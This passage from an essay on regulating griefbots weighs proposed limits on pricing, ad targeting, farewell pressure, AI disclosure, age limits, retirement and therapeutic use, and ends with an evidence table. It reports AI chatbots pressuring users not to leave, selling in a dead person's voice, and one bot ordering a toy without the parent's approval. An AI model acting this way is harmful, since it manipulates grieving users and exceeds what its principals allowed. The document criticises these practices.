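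The archive in case A meets nearly all of these criteria. Joshua Barbeau's simulation of his fiancée doesn't, because there is no public record that she agreed to it. Most griefbots made after a death would fail for the same reason. That may be the right result if the dead have a claim over what others say in their name, but research on mourners can't establish such a claim. The dead person's consent also does little to protect the buyer, since a dying mother could authorise a griefbot that later pressures her daughter to subscribe.

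Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *Beloved Afterlives* that consent at the start doesn't settle what happens when the company changes its model or a relative takes control. Michael Bommer willingly recorded 300 phrases for his AI version, but his wife was unsure whether she would use it after his death. Shi and DiFranzo conclude that she should be free to leave it switched off, and that the company shouldn't treat this as a failure to remember him.

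### Limits on selling

Clear prices and easy cancellation are the least controversial limits, and funeral regulators have long required clear prices. A griefbot company would state what a subscription costs over one year and over five. Customers would cancel on an ordinary settings page, without having to tell a bot imitating the dead person that they were leaving. A free trial would end unless the customer chose to pay.

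The evidence is strongest for requiring trials to lapse unless the customer chooses to subscribe. The NatCen review found that bereaved people often put decisions off and keep existing arrangements, so automatic renewal will probably charge some people who never decided to subscribe. Most of that evidence comes from funerals and medical decisions, but the rule would cost little and would also help customers who aren't grieving. Price lists did little to reduce spending on funerals, so their purpose here should be to tell mourners what they are agreeing to.

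Lindemann worries that a company could raise the fee once Stella depends on her grandmother's griefbot. A price list wouldn't address this, but the company could promise existing customers a fixed price for several years. However, if running costs rise, a small company that can't raise its prices may close, which could be worse for Stella than paying a little more. Long notice of any increase, with a copy of her data, might protect her nearly as well as a fixed price.

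A ban on targeting the newly bereaved would stop the advert in case B. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's principle of mutual consent points towards such a ban, because it requires companies to get people's agreement before introducing them to a griefbot. Grief research gives some support too, since reminders of the dead tend to hurt most soon after the loss. The evidence that the widower can't judge an advert six days after his wife's death is weaker, but the ban doesn't depend on it, because he never invited advertisers to use her death as a reason to contact him.

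If the rule protected people for three months after a death, companies would have to find out who had recently lost someone, which is the very thing he might object to. A simpler rule would forbid companies to use obituaries, funeral records or signs of grief in private messages to choose who sees an advert. Some mourners would then miss a product they would have liked, but they could still search for it or see an advert shown to everybody.

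The case for a compulsory waiting period is weaker. Some papers in the NatCen review suggested giving bereaved people more time to think. Lindemann's proposal would in effect impose a wait of at least six months, the minimum for a diagnosis of prolonged grief disorder. But nobody knows whether grief impairs buying decisions or, if it does, for how long. A compulsory wait would also turn away a man who wanted to spend one evening saying goodbye to his wife soon after her funeral.

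A milder version would put a week between the end of a free trial and the first payment. The woman in case C could then decide without hearing her mother's voice. This could backfire, because a week without the voice might make her miss it more. Companies could test the gap by giving it to a random half of their customers and comparing how many in each half subscribe and how many are still glad months later that they did. A right to a refund would be even less intrusive, but it would be least useful to people who put decisions off.

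Lindemann, Spitale and Germani, and Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska all object to adverts in the dead person's voice. In an essay for The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, Klugman imagines a girl who tells the AI version of her father that she wants a toy. The griefbot orders it without asking her mother, who later finds the bill.

No experiment has measured how well such adverts work on mourners. The argument against them is mainly philosophical and rests on the misplaced trust in case D, which a label might not remove. It is strong because it doesn't depend on grief making people gullible.

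The main drawback of the ban is that adverts pay for the free versions that people like Bianca need. But a company can show adverts in a separate box without making the griefbot of her grandmother recommend anything. The ban should also cover questions a griefbot asks on an advertiser's behalf, because the grandson would answer them out of the same misplaced trust.

### Limits on the conversation

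Farewell pressure, meaning messages that discourage a user from leaving, is the design problem with the best experimental evidence. A rule against it would require a griefbot to answer a goodbye with a plain goodbye, and would ban pleas to stay, hints at a secret and payment screens straight after an emotional message. De Freitas and colleagues' experiments showed that such messages make people stay longer, though nobody has measured the effect on mourners. Users lose so little from a polite goodbye that there is no good reason to wait for a study of mourners before adopting the rule.

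A griefbot that never says "so soon?" might seem cold if the real mother always said it when her daughter got up to leave, as many polite hosts do. The company could let the daughter add such phrases herself, as long as they never appear when she is cancelling or deciding whether to pay.

A more serious problem is that a user who says goodbye may be suicidal. If a woman tells the imitation of her mother that she will be joining her soon, a cheerful goodbye is a terrible answer. The rule therefore needs an exception for signs of danger, when the griefbot should stop imitating the dead person and direct the user to human help. Manning and colleagues gave their participants information about counselling. Shi and DiFranzo examined the public pages of 93 memorial, pet and persona services and found that 40 promised comfort, healing or similar benefits without listing a crisis resource.

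Notifications can also draw people into conversations. In AlphaGalileo's *Deadbots and regulation*, the researcher Jiménez criticises griefbots that send notifications to keep mourners "hooked". Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would ban notifications outside the griefbot's own platform. That ban seems too strict for a son who wants a reminder on his father's birthday. Leaving notifications off until a user asks for them would respect his wishes, though nobody has measured how much it would help other people.

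Almost everyone who proposes safeguards for griefbots wants them to disclose that they are AI. Amy Kurzweil and Daniel Story go further, suggesting that a griefbot should sometimes step out of character to check on the user. One clear notice is easy to justify, especially for people who didn't set up the griefbot themselves, like the elderly mother who mistook Super Brain's avatar for her son. Only 34 of the 93 services in Shi and DiFranzo's audit had a clear AI label, although some of the others made their use of AI fairly obvious from context.

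Repeating the notice is harder to justify, because most users already know what it says. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) studied teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots and found that knowing the AI was artificial didn't prevent guilt, grief or distress. A well-timed notice might still help users keep their distance, as the software's mistakes did for some people in *Remember You*, but it might also hurt someone who was finally saying something difficult.

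Shi and DiFranzo propose a more informative notice, which would show for each sentence whether the dead person recorded it, the software retrieved it from their writing, or the model made it up. Users often don't know this. The woman whose griefbot described a windy day and a scarf, for example, could have seen at once that the story was invented. Labelling sentences this way would be easy for an archive but harder for a language model, which often mixes a real memory with an invented detail in the same sentence.

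Users should be able to choose third-person mode, but there isn't yet enough evidence to make it the default. Morris and Brubaker suspected that first-person mode was riskier for close relatives, but many of the participants in Manning and colleagues' study treated the third-person narrator as the dead person anyway. That study didn't follow anyone over time, so third-person mode might still prove safer.

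The case for age limits is mostly precautionary. In one of Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's scenarios, eight-year-old Sam talks to a griefbot that his mother prepared before she died. When he refers to her in the past tense, it replies, "Mom will always be there for you", and later it describes meeting him in person. The researchers cite Sherry Turkle's work, in which children became closely attached to digital toys and considered them "alive enough". Nowaczyk-Basińska told Science News that if nobody can prove griefbots harmless to children, access should be restricted by age.

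Almost nothing children use could be proved harmless, but Sam's scenario does give a good reason for caution. An adult can dismiss a griefbot's promise that her dead mother will visit, while Sam may wait for the visit. An age limit makes more sense for griefbots that generate new sentences than for recordings. It would be cruel to stop a 15-year-old girl from playing the stories her father recorded for her. A sudden ban could also hurt children who already use a griefbot. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that several users described Character.ai's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s as "absolute hell".

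### Retiring a griefbot and closing a service

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would require companies to retire a griefbot when the person who supplied the data asks, and to offer users a respectful way to stop. Bianca had neither option. They also suggest retiring griefbots automatically after a period without use, much as Google deletes accounts inactive for at least two years.

The most relevant evidence on endings comes from Poonsiriwong and colleagues, who analysed about 800 Reddit posts by people whose relationships with AI companions had ended or changed. People who chose to end the relationship seemed better able to move on. When a company had changed the chatbot, many users kept trying to restore the old version. One user kept feeding saved conversations into the chatbot despite knowing this wouldn't work, and wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain".

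This is suggestive, but people who choose to leave may already be more ready to do so than people whose chatbot changes overnight. Reddit users who write about losing a companion aren't typical users, and their companions mostly didn't imitate anyone who had died. Still, a company needs a good reason to refuse a user who wants to stop, and it is hard to think of one that would justify keeping the chatbot of Bianca's grandmother running.

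Poonsiriwong and colleagues also designed, but didn't test, a companion that proposes its own ending and tells the user that her new social skills will stay with her. A griefbot should be more careful, because a final speech in a mother's voice would invent a farewell she never gave and could draw back someone who was trying to leave. One Reddit user had quit with the rule "no 'one last message'". Any closing ceremony should therefore be optional, and the company should speak as itself.

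Automatic retirement is riskier because mourners don't use griefbots on a schedule. A daughter might open hers only on the tenth anniversary of her mother's death and find that the company has deleted it. Relatives may also disagree. If a brother wants the griefbot deleted but his sister talks to it every Sunday, the company can stop contacting him and keep it for her. Shi and DiFranzo would let the brother challenge the griefbot and ask for a review, but wouldn't give him an automatic veto.

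Advance notice and data export would help users when a company closes. Users of the companion app Soulmate held digital funerals when it shut down. Only 15 of the 93 services in Shi and DiFranzo's audit offered a clear way to export data. One person coded the pages, the search was mainly in English and the sample included static memorials, so the figure isn't a reliable estimate for griefbots worldwide. Companies may also offer better export options after a customer signs up.

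Export has limits too, because a son can keep his mother's recordings but probably not the software that answered his questions. He might also be tempted to use saved conversations to keep rebuilding a simulation of her, like the Reddit user who couldn't stop. That would be a poor reason to withhold the files, which are often his own family's letters and voice notes. He should be able to download them at any time, since a bankrupt company may have no staff left to send them or warn him that it is closing.

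### Medical devices and grief therapy

Lindemann suggests regulating griefbots as medical devices for prolonged grief disorder. A company would have to show in trials that its griefbot harmed nobody and helped people with the disorder. Patients would then use it for limited periods under psychological or psychiatric supervision. Lindemann also expects the rules on patient data to prevent hidden adverts.

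The proposal's one big advantage is that somebody would have to find out whether griefbots work. But the evidence that they would help people with the disorder is thin. Lindemann's main example is the South Korean mother's single virtual-reality meeting, which followed a script. The proposal would also exclude most mourners, because few have the disorder. And a regulator can ban hidden adverts without requiring anyone to see a psychiatrist.

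Hatherley and colleagues object on practical grounds that a regulator could classify HereAfter AI or Project December as a medical device, but hardly Replika or Character.ai, which people use for many other things. They add that splitting responsibility between medical and AI regulators could let companies avoid both.

Their own proposal, published in 2026, is to use griefbots within therapy. It leaves open how to regulate griefbots used outside it. A therapist might first ask a patient to write to the dead person, then to speak to an empty chair and answer as that person, and only later to talk to a griefbot. Making the griefbot could be part of the treatment, because the patient has to decide what she wants to remember. The therapist would then help her gradually use it less.

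The therapist could also screen out people for whom a griefbot is a bad idea, such as those with severe traumatic stress, delusions or religious beliefs that rule out symbolic contact with the dead. Christi Angel, a practising Christian, was very distressed when a griefbot imitating her dead partner told her he was in hell. A therapist who knew about her faith might have advised her against using it, or at least helped her afterwards.

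But therapists don't supervise every conversation a client has with a griefbot. In one of Hatherley and colleagues' examples, a therapist asks Eric to talk to an imitation of his mother over the coming week and keep a journal. The therapist won't learn what happened until the next session. If the griefbot is designed to press Eric to stay when he tries to leave, he will face that pressure alone, like any other customer. Griefbots used in therapy therefore need the same limits as other griefbots on adverts and on pressuring users who try to leave.

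In therapy, deepfakes may be safer than griefbots, because software gives the therapist the dead person's face but the therapist chooses every word. Hatherley and colleagues prefer griefbots in some respects, because the patient helps create them and they can reproduce the dead person's way of writing. For a fragile patient, though, the therapist's control over what she hears seems to matter more than a better likeness.

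Therapy also costs far more than most griefbots. Project December charges $10, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *From mourning to machine*. A basic Chinese avatar has cost as little as 20 yuan (about $3), though custom video avatars can cost thousands of dollars. Shear's grief treatment takes 16 sessions. At an assumed $150 per session, it would cost $2,400, as much as four years of a griefbot subscription at $50 a month. Insurance may cover some of it, but often only with a diagnosis, and many people have no grief therapist nearby.

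Therapy is still much the better choice for someone with prolonged grief disorder, because randomised trials support it and none supports griefbots. But missing a grandmother and wanting to hear her voice on Sundays isn't an illness, and therapy would be an expensive response to it. Hatherley and colleagues themselves say that griefbots aren't ready for clinical use, so the sensible next step is a trial that compares grief therapy alone with grief therapy plus a griefbot.

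### Freedom, culture and ordinary chatbots

Hatherley and colleagues call it infantilising to assume that grieving people can't tell fiction from reality. Paternalism is a strong objection to a compulsory wait or a prescription requirement, but barely an objection to a ban on pressuring users when they say goodbye, because such a ban takes no choice away from them.

Safeguards can also be intrusive. *Afterglow* (2026), a study of AI for people who have lost a pet, reports conditional support for intervening to prevent harm to others but resistance to a moderator that seemed to monitor grief itself. Scoring every customer's sadness might help a griefbot company protect a few people, but it would also mean spying on everyone and would give the company very useful information for selling. If rules limited what the software may do, the company would need to know much less about how each customer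 feels.

Nowaczyk-Basińska doubts that any single ethical framework could suit every culture. A family that greets its ancestors every morning might find third-person mode disrespectful, while another family might find first-person mode blasphemous. These differences are a good reason to let users choose the mode, but a poor one for letting companies hide fees, since people who disagree about how to address the dead can all want to know what they are paying.

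Rules for griefbot companies could also push mourners towards general-purpose chatbots. Most participants in *Remember You* had already used one, so a widower who faces a waiting period at a specialist company might make his griefbot in ChatGPT the same night. The model bill from EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, covers all chatbots and protects adults as well as children. This approach suits hidden adverts and pressure on users who try to say goodbye, because a regulator can forbid both whether or not a chatbot is imitating anyone.

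Limits that apply only to griefbots are harder to extend to other chatbots. A rule could require a general chatbot to follow them once a user asks it to speak as her dead mother, but she could avoid this by not mentioning the death. She could also run a model on her own computer, where no company can enforce a waiting period. She would lose some safeguards, but nobody would be using her mother's voice to sell her anything.

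### How well the evidence supports each limit

| Limit | Main support | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Clear prices, easy cancellation and trials that lapse | Studies of how mourners make decisions | Supported now |
| No use of a death to target adverts | Privacy, and research on early grief | Supported now |
| Compulsory wait or cooling-off period | Limited evidence that grief impairs decisions | Plausible but untested |
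| No adverts in the dead person's voice | Philosophical argument about misplaced trust | Supported now |
| No farewell pressure, except to respond to danger | Audit and randomised experiments on companion chatbots | Supported now |
| Notifications off until requested | Arguments and invented scenarios | Plausible but untested |
| One clear AI notice | Honesty, and a known case of deception | Supported now |
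| Repeated AI notices | Interviews, with mixed implications | Plausible but untested |
| Labels for recorded and invented sentences | Reports of invented memories | Plausible but untested |
| Third-person mode by default | One small study, which gives little sign of greater distance | Unsupported |
| Adults only, for griefbots that generate new sentences | Precaution, and research on toys and companion apps | Plausible but untested |
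| Retirement when the user asks | Users' control, and posts about AI companions | Supported now |
| Automatic deletion after inactivity | Argument only, with a risk of a second loss | Unsupported |
| Notice of closure, and data export at any time | Users' claim to their own material, and reports of distress after shutdowns | Supported now |
| Griefbots only for people with a diagnosis | No trials, and most mourners excluded | Unsupported |
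| Griefbots as part of grief therapy | Similarity to existing therapeutic exercises | Plausible but untested |

*The grades take into account what each limit would cost mourners as well as the evidence that it would help them.*
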